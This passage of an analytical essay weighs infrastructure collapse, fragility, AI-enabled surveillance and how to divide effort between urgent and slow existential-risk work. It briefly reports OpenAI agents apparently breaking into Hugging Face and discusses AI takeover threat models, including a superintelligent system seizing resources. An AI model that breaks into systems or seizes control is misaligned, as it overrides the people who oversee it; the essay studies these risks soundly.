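The number of attacks explains more. The IMF found that it had more than doubled since the start of the pandemic. When there are more losses, the largest one tends to be larger, even if attacks are no more severe on average. For some common patterns of loss, doubling the number of incidents roughly doubles the typical largest loss. Companies have also become more willing to report attacks, and regulators have pressed them to do so.

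The five cases don't show a clear trend. Of the three with a dollar estimate, NotPetya is the oldest and has the highest total, but its figure includes losses among customers, most of which the other two estimates leave out. The IMF's data cover cyber incidents and would miss most blackouts. So there is some evidence that the largest losses to individual companies are growing, but much less evidence that worldwide disruptions are growing.

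### What a record without a catastrophe can show

No connected disruption has caused a worldwide collapse of essential services. Counting from the flash crash, that is 16 years without such a collapse. This record would be fairly likely if the yearly chance of a collapse were 1%, and would still happen about one time in five if the chance were 10%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower by about four to one.

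A moderate risk is much harder to rule out. By the usual 95% standard, 16 years without a collapse exclude only a yearly chance above about 17%, which would make a collapse likely within a decade. To exclude a yearly chance above 1%, we would need about 300 years without a collapse, and the networks would have to stay much the same throughout, but they have changed a great deal in just these 16 years.

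Smaller failures offer another way to estimate the risk. Insurers often assume that large losses follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss above *x*₀ also exceeds some larger amount *x* is

(*x*₀/*x*)^*α*

The exponent *α* describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. If *α* is one, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, and if *α* is two, it is a hundred times as rare.

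Suppose a $10 billion disruption happens once a decade. If *α* is one, we should expect a $10 trillion disruption, nearly a tenth of world output, once in 10,000 years. But if we estimated that *α* from only five large losses, the 95% range would run from about 0.3 to 2, and the expected frequency could be anywhere from once a century to once in 14 million years. Even that range is valid only if the largest disruptions happen in the same way as the smaller ones. A $10 trillion loss might require the failure of the banks, power grids and repair crews that ended the smaller disruptions. If so, we could learn little about it from five losses in which they kept working.

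## Whether a connected disruption could become an existential catastrophe

People have recovered from every connected disruption so far. To be an existential catastrophe, a disruption would have to kill everyone, leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild, or cause another event that did either. Killing everyone directly is the least likely of the three. If a collapse killed 99.9% of the world's 8.2 billion people, 8.2 million would remain. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which a collapse would cause only if fewer than about one person in 1.6 million survived.

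### How complexity might lead to collapse

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and worries about drawing a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that useful inventions could be enough to destroy a civilisation. New technologies often depend on older ones, so civilisation comes to rely on more and more parts. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

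His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its parts. If the parts fail independently, with yearly probabilities *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails in a given year is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each of these failed in 1% of years, a farm would fail in about 3%. A modern farm also needs satellite positioning, computer chips, remote servers and much else. If it had 50 such needs, each with the same failure rate, it would fail in 39% of years. If every need also had a backup that failed independently at the same rate, the farm would fail in only 0.5% of years.

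Manheim's concern is that people lose their backups as experienced workers leave and owners throw out old equipment. For example, a dairy farm that used to keep its records on paper may be unable to feed its cows if its ordering software stops working. He thinks the danger is probably not critical yet. He also lists three assumptions, and says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming or communication, new technology keeps adding efficiency at the expense of resilience.
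2. Economic growth doesn't make resources so abundant that people can easily afford resilience.
3. Some weaknesses remain hard to find until they cause a failure.

Even if individual systems become fragile, civilisation would collapse only if three further conditions held. First, people must have no simpler system to fall back on. Second, failures must be rare enough that, before one occurs, people have built systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace. Third, failures must either spread from system to system or share a cause.

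There is good evidence that failures can share a cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. The CrowdStrike outage is another example. There is weaker evidence that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, because large outages happen every few years and engineers learn from them. Manheim replies that companies spend just enough on reliability to make failures rarer, which lets complexity build up and makes the next failure larger. If he is right, a long period without outages should worry us more than a run of medium-sized ones.

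He also gives an economic reason to expect companies to spend too little on resilience, which supports the claim that the danger is neglected. A company can lose no more than its own value, even if its failure costs others far more. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of a failure that would destroy it and cost other people $40 billion. Its owners should pay up to $100 million to remove that risk, but removing it is worth $500 million to society.

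The hypothesis does little to help estimate the risk for the coming decade. Manheim gives no rate at which fragility grows, and even a small constant risk of collapse becomes a near certainty over unlimited time. The case for an existential catastrophe also depends on what happens after a collapse.

### Food after a long loss of industry

Hunger would probably kill more people than the initial failure. Most people depend for survival on high-yield crops, factory-made fertiliser and farm machinery, according to Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. Food production also relies heavily on a few staple grains, companies and countries. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect that the world's population would fall to a much lower level without industrial farming, but they don't estimate how low.

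The harm from an outage depends heavily on how long it lasts. A two-week power cut ruins refrigerated food and stops payments, but farmers can still plant the next crop. If fertiliser plants and refineries stay closed through a planting season, the next harvest shrinks, and without fuel, drivers can't deliver what farmers do grow. Cities would then be the first to run short of food.

People could ration food and eat grain that farmers now feed to animals. But governments might make the shortage worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when food prices jump, countries often restrict exports, which usually raises prices further. Still, a disruption would have to stop industry on several continents for many months to bring down farming worldwide, whereas the Iberian blackout lasted 16 hours. Without physical damage to equipment, repeated attacks or a war, it's hard to see what would keep industry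 shut for that long.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

Arnscheidt and colleagues define collapse as a rapid change after which the global system can no longer provide most people with the means to live. They regard recovery as an open question.

One reason for pessimism is that survivors might be unable to industrialize again, because people have already burned most of the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. Cheap coal helped people build machines, which gave them access to still more energy, and this feedback may have driven much of the industrial revolution. On the other hand, survivors could find metal in the ruins of cities far more easily than their ancestors could extract it from ore. They would also have books, tools and, for at least the first generation, people who remembered how things worked.

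Survivors might also live in scattered groups that are too small to share out the work of farming, defence and teaching. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that having enough people to cooperate could require a much larger population than avoiding inbreeding does. If every group shrank below the size it needed, humanity could die out even though the Earth remained habitable.

A slow recovery is not an existential catastrophe in itself. If rebuilding took a thousand years, the delay would add only about a 0.1% chance of extinction at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for natural risks. If scattered survivors faced a risk of 1% per century, the delay would add nearly 10%. Someone who counts only people now alive would see little difference between these cases, because the collapse would already have killed most of them.

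*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a weaker version of Manheim's idea, in which collapse isn't inevitable but rebuilding even once would be very difficult, and humanity might have to do it several times. If the chance of recovering from each collapse were 90%, the chance of recovering from five in a row would be only 59%. It could be lower if each civilisation used up resources that the next one needed. A society might also rebuild but with much worse values, which could be an existential catastrophe if those values lasted.

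To see how these steps combine, suppose a severe connected disruption has a 20% chance in the coming decade, one such disruption in a hundred leads to worldwide collapse, and one collapse in ten is permanent. The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is then 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. All three inputs are invented, and the second and third are the hardest to estimate because nobody has observed a worldwide collapse.

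### Slow accumulation

A series of smaller failures might be enough to cause a collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a single event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a goal its makers gave it. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

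She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Since the late 2020s, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
2. Convincing fakes have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. The United States and China lead rival economic blocs.
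3. An AI-driven cyber attack then hits power grids on three continents at once.
4. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and errors in AI systems disrupt healthcare and communication.
5. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilisation collapses and can't recover.

The early steps extend trends that are already visible, but the scenario includes no reason why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply supports the claim that a collapse could spread quickly, but not the claim that it would be permanent.

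A better reply is that a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside it to help. Spanish engineers restarted their grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, which wouldn't have been available if those countries had also lost power. But although a lack of outside help would slow recovery, it wouldn't be enough to make the collapse permanent.

Damage accumulates only if it outpaces repair. Suppose we could measure a society's capacity to cope on a scale from 0 to 100. Each shock removes 10 points, and people restore up to 6 points a year. If a shock comes every two years, society recovers fully before the next one. If one comes every year, it loses about 4 points a year and is down to around 60 after a decade. It might then be unable to survive a shock that it would have survived at 100.

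Technicians have repaired machines much faster than new failures have broken them. Trust in a government or a court may take far longer to restore, and nobody has measured that recovery on such a scale. Kasirzadeh's scenario also allows for temporary recoveries, so recovering from one outage doesn't refute it. A fairer test would be whether institutions take longer than before to recover from similar shocks. She proposes monitoring for such warning signs, but accepts that researchers don't yet know which signs to look for.

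### Making other dangers worse

A disruption could contribute to an existential catastrophe by making something else more likely to destroy civilisation, even if it wouldn't do so itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace several paths of this kind that begin with existing AI and don't require human-level AI.

One way a connected disruption could become an existential catastrophe is by contributing to a nuclear war. Competition over AI raises tension between nuclear powers, and better tools for cyber attack may give one side more access to the other's secrets. Both could make a first strike more likely. A disruption that cut off a government's warning systems during a crisis could add to the danger, because its leaders might mistake an accident for the start of an attack. Leaders who feared a missile strike would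 have minutes or hours to work out what had happened, whereas OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

If Ord is right that a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe, most full-scale wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. At that ratio, a disruption that raised the chance of full-scale war by one percentage point would add about 0.02 percentage points of existential risk.

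A connected disruption could also lead to existential catastrophe by worsening a pandemic. Quarantine and vaccination work only if people trust the authorities enough to take part, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI-driven social media weakens this trust by spreading falsehoods. AI might also help someone design a pathogen, and international defences against biological weapons are weak. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's comparison that the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly budget of $1.4 million is less than the cost of running an average McDonald's restaurant. If a disruption also stopped laboratories from sharing data or factories from shipping vaccines, an outbreak would have longer to spread.

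AI could also become more dangerous. Governments or companies racing each other may skip safety work, and people busy with a rival or an emergency have less time for dangers that seem further away. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that misinformation could delay action on climate change. They expect no effect on natural risks such as asteroids beyond the general damage to governments' ability to respond.

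They deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, but AI may, for example, help defenders detect cyber attacks as well as help attackers carry them out. They also don't estimate how much any path raises the risk. The large experiments on individual social media users found little or no quick effect on polarisation, so the claims about social media depend on it changing whole societies. Most of the paths involve no failure of services, so they support the view that AI is a risk factor more than the view that a connected disruption is one.

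Arnscheidt and colleagues separate the hazard, such as an eruption or a pandemic, from society's vulnerability to it and from the process that amplifies the damage. A network disruption could be the hazard, but dependence on networks can also make society vulnerable to other hazards. If a severe pandemic kept so many engineers at home that power and communications started to fail, people would die because they depended on those networks. Reducing this dependence would therefore help even if networks never failed on their own.

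They also describe latent risk, which becomes active only under certain conditions. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, they would have to keep spraying. A collapse that grounded the aircraft would cause very rapid warming while people were struggling to recover.

### How much a risk factor adds

Suppose other existential risks total 2% for the coming decade if no severe connected disruption happens. This is close to the 1.8% that results from spreading Ord's one-in-six estimate evenly over the century. Suppose also that a disruption has a 20% chance of happening and would multiply those risks by 1.5, to 3%. The total is then

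0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance of such a disruption or its effect on other risks. With these inputs, the disruption adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe, ten times the invented figure for permanent collapse.

If the other risks total *R* without a disruption, and a disruption has probability *q* and multiplies those risks by *m*, the total risk is *R*(1 + *q*(*m* − 1)). The table shows the total risk for *R* = 2%.

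| Chance of a disruption | Multiplies other risks by 1.1 | By 1.5 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.01% | 2.05% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.04% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 4% |

The multiplier of 1.5 is an average over the whole decade, so a brief disruption would have to raise other risks by much more while its effects lasted. If it raised them for only one year, they would have to reach six times their normal level, and if for only a month, about 60 times. A short outage could therefore matter this much only if it had lasting consequences, such as a war, or struck during a crisis that was already very dangerous.

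A disruption might also lower some risks. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 60% of the century's total existential risk. If the same share applies to the 2% baseline, AI accounts for 1.2 percentage points. A long loss of electricity and chip production would slow AI development. If the disruption halved the AI risk and doubled everything else, the total would rise from 2% to 2.2%. The multiplier would be 1.1, and a 20% chance of such a disruption would add 0.04 percentage points. The delay might also give safety researchers more time, if they still had working computers.

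### Lasting control through brain implants

Connected technology could also destroy humanity's prospects while working as its owners intended. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Brain-computer interfaces are one proposed way that a dictatorship could stay in power.

Doctors already use electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers have turned brain signals into speech. The argument is that medical need and commercial competition will produce cheap devices that can both read and influence what people feel. A government with access to them could detect disloyalty before anyone acted on it, and punish or suppress it. The regime would then be safe from revolt, while nuclear weapons protected it from invasion. Democracies would still sometimes become dictatorships, but the change would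 no longer be reversed, so every major country could eventually become a dictatorship.

Proponents have estimated the risk for the next hundred years by multiplying five guesses.

| Step | Cautious guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and popularise advanced devices | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% | 70% |
| Such regimes take over all the major powers | 5% | 10% |
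| Their control reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Even the cautious total is more than eight times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. For comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5% over a thousand years, or about 0.5% per century if spread evenly.

The result depends heavily on the 5% chance that such regimes take over all the major powers, and there is almost no evidence for that figure. If it were 0.5%, the cautious total would fall to 0.085%, slightly below Ord's figure for nuclear war. The estimate also includes dictatorships that would have lasted without implants, so it overstates the risk that implants add.

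Development may also be slower than expected. In a 2011 survey, 64% of researchers in the field expected prostheses controlled by brain signals to be on the market within ten years, but they were not on sale in 2020. Reading and controlling thoughts requires slow experiments on living brains, so human-level AI may well arrive first and change the situation completely. Free societies might also use this technology to protect themselves, for instance by checking that soldiers intend to keep an oath to the constitution.

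A dictator would also have to get the devices into people who didn't want them. In a country of 100 million, implanting even a fifth of the population would take 20 million operations. A government that could force this on its citizens would already have most of the control the implants are supposed to provide. The problem would be smaller if people had already bought the devices for other reasons. But a regime that relied on the implants would itself be vulnerable to common-cause failure, because one faulty update could free millions of people at once.

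AI surveillance requires no surgery, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found it spreading among both democracies and autocracies faster than experts had generally understood. Cameras and phone records can help a government find its opponents, but they can't make people loyal, so the argument that a regime relying on them would last forever is weaker.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can argue that a failure stops spreading once it disables enough of its own network. A computer virus needs working computers, a rumour needs working phones, and a run on a bank stops when the bank closes. Kurt Cobb makes a similar point about diseases and AI in *Dangers from future technologies?* (Resilience, 2023). He argues that if a collapse isolated communities from one another, an engineered virus could not reach them, and AI would lose the infrastructure it needs. But he also thinks climate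 change, pollution and the loss of resources may drive humanity to extinction first.

This limit protects communities the failure hasn't reached, but comes too late for the others. If a power failure stops spreading because every station in the region has shut down, the region is still without power. Travel restrictions also do little once infected people are in most countries.

People also improvise, as Maersk's staff did when they worked by hand after NotPetya. About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, many of them in poor countries where families grow some of their own food. They would suffer if imports of fuel, fertiliser and medicine stopped, but they already know how to live with much less technology. A disaster that ended modern life in rich cities might leave many rural communities intact.

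Repair has also been faster than damage so far. Even after the worst outages, people restored most services within days or weeks and usually took steps to make a repeat less likely. A worldwide failure would give every government and company a reason to fix it, while a slow problem that hurts only some of them would not.

A collapse would be permanent only if every group of survivors failed to rebuild. Suppose a disaster left 100 separate communities, each with only a 5% chance of eventually rebuilding an industrial civilisation. If their chances were independent, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeded. Over thousands of years, one success might be enough, because the others could learn from it.

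The strongest objection to this calculation is that the chances may not be independent. If no one can industrialise without easily reached fossil fuels, all 100 communities face the same obstacle, just as three controllers can share the same software fault. Manheim could also point out that people improvise with skills and equipment they might later lose. The repair record is also limited, because it covers only accidents and attacks that ended. Attackers who kept returning, or AI agents that found new weaknesses while engineers fixed the old ones, could cause damage faster than it could be repaired. But AI agents would also need electricity and computers, so destroying the infrastructure completely would stop them too.

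These replies show that a permanent collapse is possible, but not that it is likely. The sceptical case is much weaker against the claim that a disruption could raise other risks. For example, restoring power would not end a nuclear war that began during a blackout.

### Which routes could run their course within a decade

The estimate for brain implants covers a hundred years, and its proponents think even that is a short time for every major country to become a dictatorship. AI surveillance could help a dictator take firm control within ten years, but whether the regime could last for centuries depends on later technology.

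In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the collapse comes in 2040, about 14 years from now, though much of the damage happens earlier. If she is right about how harms build up, work to prevent such a collapse would have to begin well before the danger was obvious. There might also be no clear moment when the catastrophe became unavoidable.

A worldwide collapse could begin within a decade if an attack or a war disabled industry on several continents. Ord would date the catastrophe to that decade if the collapse could never be reversed, although the survivors might not know this for generations. Manheim's account of gradually growing fragility gives no particular reason to expect a collapse so soon.

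A disruption that set off a nuclear war could run its course much faster. The Spanish grid failed in under half a minute, and a government that misread such a failure could start a war the same day. Pandemics and unsafe AI would take longer, but if a disruption weakened the response to either, the effects could appear within months or a few years.

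## How to divide effort between urgent and slow work

Even if half of this century's danger falls in the coming decade, slow work may do more good than urgent work, as long as it finishes in time. A student starting a five-year doctorate today may be trying to prevent the same catastrophe as an adviser starting a six-month project.

### When an hour of work is worth most

In 2014, when most experts expected human-level AI to be decades away, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* listed five effects that make an hour of work more valuable at some times than at others. Only one of them, nearsightedness, is a reason to wait. People see distant dangers less clearly than close ones, so early work is more likely to be misdirected. A researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may then learn that another danger was larger, that regulation mattered more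 than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

The other four effects favour starting early. Course setting means working out where effort should go. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs generalists, the sooner somebody notices, the less training is wasted. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability, such as a degree, which is worth more early in a career because there are more years to use it.

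Growth means using labour to get more labour. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work two or three decades later. Recruitment can increase labour faster, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

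Serial depth refers to work whose stages can't overlap. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, no matter how many of them are hired. Ord was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought it plausible that such research, done early, was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, but he had no data for that figure. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was credible or give the field academic standing.

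This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, and many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner. By his reasoning, much of the effort on AI should have moved from recruitment to specific research by now. The original order still makes sense for dangers that are decades away.

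### Extra weight for early dangers

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do specific research early. If a danger comes early, only the people working now can help, and each of them matters more because less work gets done in total than if the danger came late, when many people would have had time to work on it.

His model compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises by about the same amount each time the total resources double. One more researcher-year then does ten times as much for a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as for one that will get 1,000. The value of work on the soon problem, divided by the value of work on the later one, is

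(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total resources the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. The subscripts stand for soon and later.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the median, they thought the soon scenario only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But the medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10, and the three multiply to 3.3, so on these figures work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much as work on the later one.

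He also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that raising the effort so far by 1% raises all later effort by 1% too. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the sooner one, which makes work on the sooner problem worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on the later one. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

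The individual guesses varied widely. Estimates of the resource ratio alone ran from 1.4 to 30, which gives answers from 0.5 to 9.9 if the other medians are unchanged. The model therefore doesn't show which kind of work is better, but it makes it unlikely that either is hundreds of times better than the other. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards more work on early scenarios, partly because he suspected that people avoid them, since an unlikely early danger usually doesn't arrive and twenty years spent preparing for it then look foolish.

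His "soon" period ends in 2035, and forecasts of AI's arrival have moved closer to that date. If AI were now equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, the first model would give 15 instead of 3.3. But funders have since put far more money into preparing for early AI, which lowers the result.

### Investing first and giving later

Some people would wait much longer than Ord suggested. In episode *#73* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues for patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $130,000 in a century and $17 million in two. Later trustees will also know more. Two hundred years ago, no donor could have known to hand out mosquito nets, because medicine had no germ theory yet.

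Trammell also argues that now is probably not the time when money does the most good. MacAskill described a similar argument to 80,000 Hours: we could have lived at any time, so living at the crucial one would be a remarkable coincidence. This is a reasonable starting point, but specific evidence, such as the recent pace of AI progress, should override it.

How fast a patient funder should spend depends on their discount rate. The simplest case in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) has one funder acting alone. If each doubling of spending also adds the same benefit, the funder should spend a share of the fund each year equal to their annual discount rate. A funder who discounts at 5% should spend 5% of the fund a year, while one who discounts only for a one-in-six chance of extinction per century should spend about 0.2%.

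Donors share causes with others who have different discount rates. Trammell cites a survey of 377 donors in the effective altruism movement, in which 44% reported no pure time preference and 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year. In his model, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one takes over afterwards. The impatient funder can also spend faster than she otherwise would, because she knows the patient one will cover the later years. A law forcing foundations to pay out a minimum each year would then be almost as bad for a small patient funder as confiscation.

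War, revolution or a financial collapse could destroy a fund before it did anything, and trustees might come to serve themselves or keep following the founder's wishes long after those wishes had come to look badly wrong. *Long term investment fund at Founders Pledge* proposes to reduce these risks by giving the fund a broad moral aim and letting it spend early if confiscation became much more likely. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, later started such a fund with $1 million. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund is to become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it then has at least $10 million.

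Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving poor people $10 billion in cash now, which they could invest at 7% a year. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits a century on their behalf is overruling them. This objection has force against waiting to fight poverty, but less against waiting to reduce existential risk, because the people who would benefit from a later gift can't invest anything today.

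For existential risk, a bigger problem with waiting to spend is that the danger may be concentrated in the near future, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. A fund worth 130 times as much in 2126 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2040, and if the danger has passed by 2126, there is almost no risk left for the money to reduce. If the risk instead stays at one in six per century, the fund could still reduce it, but in Thorstad's model reducing a constant risk is worth little. Waiting works best if the danger lasts for a few centuries and then ends. The case for waiting is therefore weakest if the danger ends soon, which is also the hypothesis that makes preventing extinction so valuable.

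### Probability times leverage

Nobody knows which scenario will come true, so each piece of work needs a value that covers all of them. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario comes true. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of scenario *i* and *L*ᵢ is the leverage of the work in it, the work is worth

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

In the invented example below, an urgent project and a slow one cost the same, and the slow one is useless if AI arrives in 2027.

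| | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 | Value at 30%, 40%, 30% | Value at 50%, 30%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage of urgent project | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Leverage of slow project | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The slow project is better under the first set of probabilities and worse under the second, even though the leverage figures are the same. Two people may therefore disagree about which project to fund only because they disagree about dates.

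Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the common assumption that leverage is highest if AI comes very soon, because few people are preparing for that and the danger is greater. It compares three possible dates for fully automated AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In 2027 the world would look much as it does now, and people working on AI safety would have more money than they could spend in time. By 2035 governments and companies would have had years of practice with AI, and China might be in the lead. By 2045 China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead.

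Forethought distinguishes work to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, from work to make the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups. Preventing takeover is worth more if the future it saves is good, and improving the future is worth more if takeover is unlikely to cancel the improvement.

Forethought thinks work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Takeover is more likely when AI comes early and develops quickly, and fewer people will have worked on preventing it by then. Experienced researchers who can start today should therefore aim at the early part of that range. Donors should aim at the later part, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well until there are trained people to hire. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that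 rate it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027.

For work on the quality of the future, Forethought favours scenarios of ten years or more. With more time, takeover becomes less likely, so any improvements are more likely to last, and people would understand the problems better. But people concerned about safety now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and they would lose much of their influence if a government took over development or if development moved to China. Forethought is unsure whether they could achieve more or less with the extra time.

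To compare the value of the futures, two contributors, Mia and Will, each guessed the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure, assuming no takeover. Each cell below gives Mia's figure, then Will's.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
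| Good enough values among those in power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

On these figures, the future is worth 29% more (Mia) or 54% more (Will) if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought puts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 58–93%. The upper figure seems to contain an error, because Forethought gives Mia's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four guesses multiply to 0.157. Multiplying the published guesses gives an advantage of 62–75%.

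These ratios are too uncertain to decide much. Mia and Will differ almost fivefold on how good the 2027 future is likely to be, and Mia calls most of her numbers "illegible guesses". Both had expected the latest date to rank first. They changed their minds mainly because they think China would have more influence by then and its leadership would concentrate power more. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. The calculation also assumes that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, so a reader who would be content with a decent future could get different ratios. Forethought thinks the more important lesson is to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of what it saves.

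### A portfolio for uncertain dates

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord argues that nobody should plan for a single date. He wants society to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into the possibility that AI arrives early than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

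He thinks they underrate work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Slow work should also depend less on the present state of the world. By 2035 there will be another American president and perhaps other leading companies, so a plan built around the people now in charge may be useless. People who warn loudly of AI in 2028 may find that nobody listens to them in 2035.

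The mix of urgent and slow work matters for the community as a whole, and each person doesn't have to do both. Someone with friends in an AI company can work on next year's models while a student trains for the 2030s. Some preparation for early AI is also still useful if AI comes late, because the researchers who did it can turn to other problems.

Ord's own example is a book. Planning, writing and publishing it and waiting for readers to act takes about five years, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book does no good when it comes too late, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Suppose the book would do *B* units of good if it were in time, and an urgent project would do *U*. The book is the better choice if

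0.8 × *B* > *U*

so it has to do only 1.25 times as much good as the urgent project. With a 50% chance of being too late, it would have to do twice as much. Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 gives a 63% chance that AI will match top experts by January 2033, and a project that paid off only then would have to do 2.7 times as much.

The figure of 1.25 depends on treating a late book as worthless, which slightly undervalues it. It also depends on the two projects costing the same, and on the urgent one certainly finishing in time and doing equal good whether AI comes early or late. Cotton-Barratt's argument counts against the last assumption. If the urgent project did five times as much good when AI came early, its expected value would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, and the book would have to do 2.25 times as much good as the urgent project does when AI comes late.

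Ord agrees that the present neglect of AI safety can matter more than the chance of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. His examples are all successes, but most books and new organisations change very little, and estimates of *B* should include those too.

### Leaving problems to later AI

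If AI will soon do research far better and more cheaply than people, perhaps people should leave some problems to it. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill argues that large donors should hold most of their money until AI is rapidly improving AI. By then, their investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold, and a charity that now takes years to hire 50 good researchers could rent thousands of AI workers at once.

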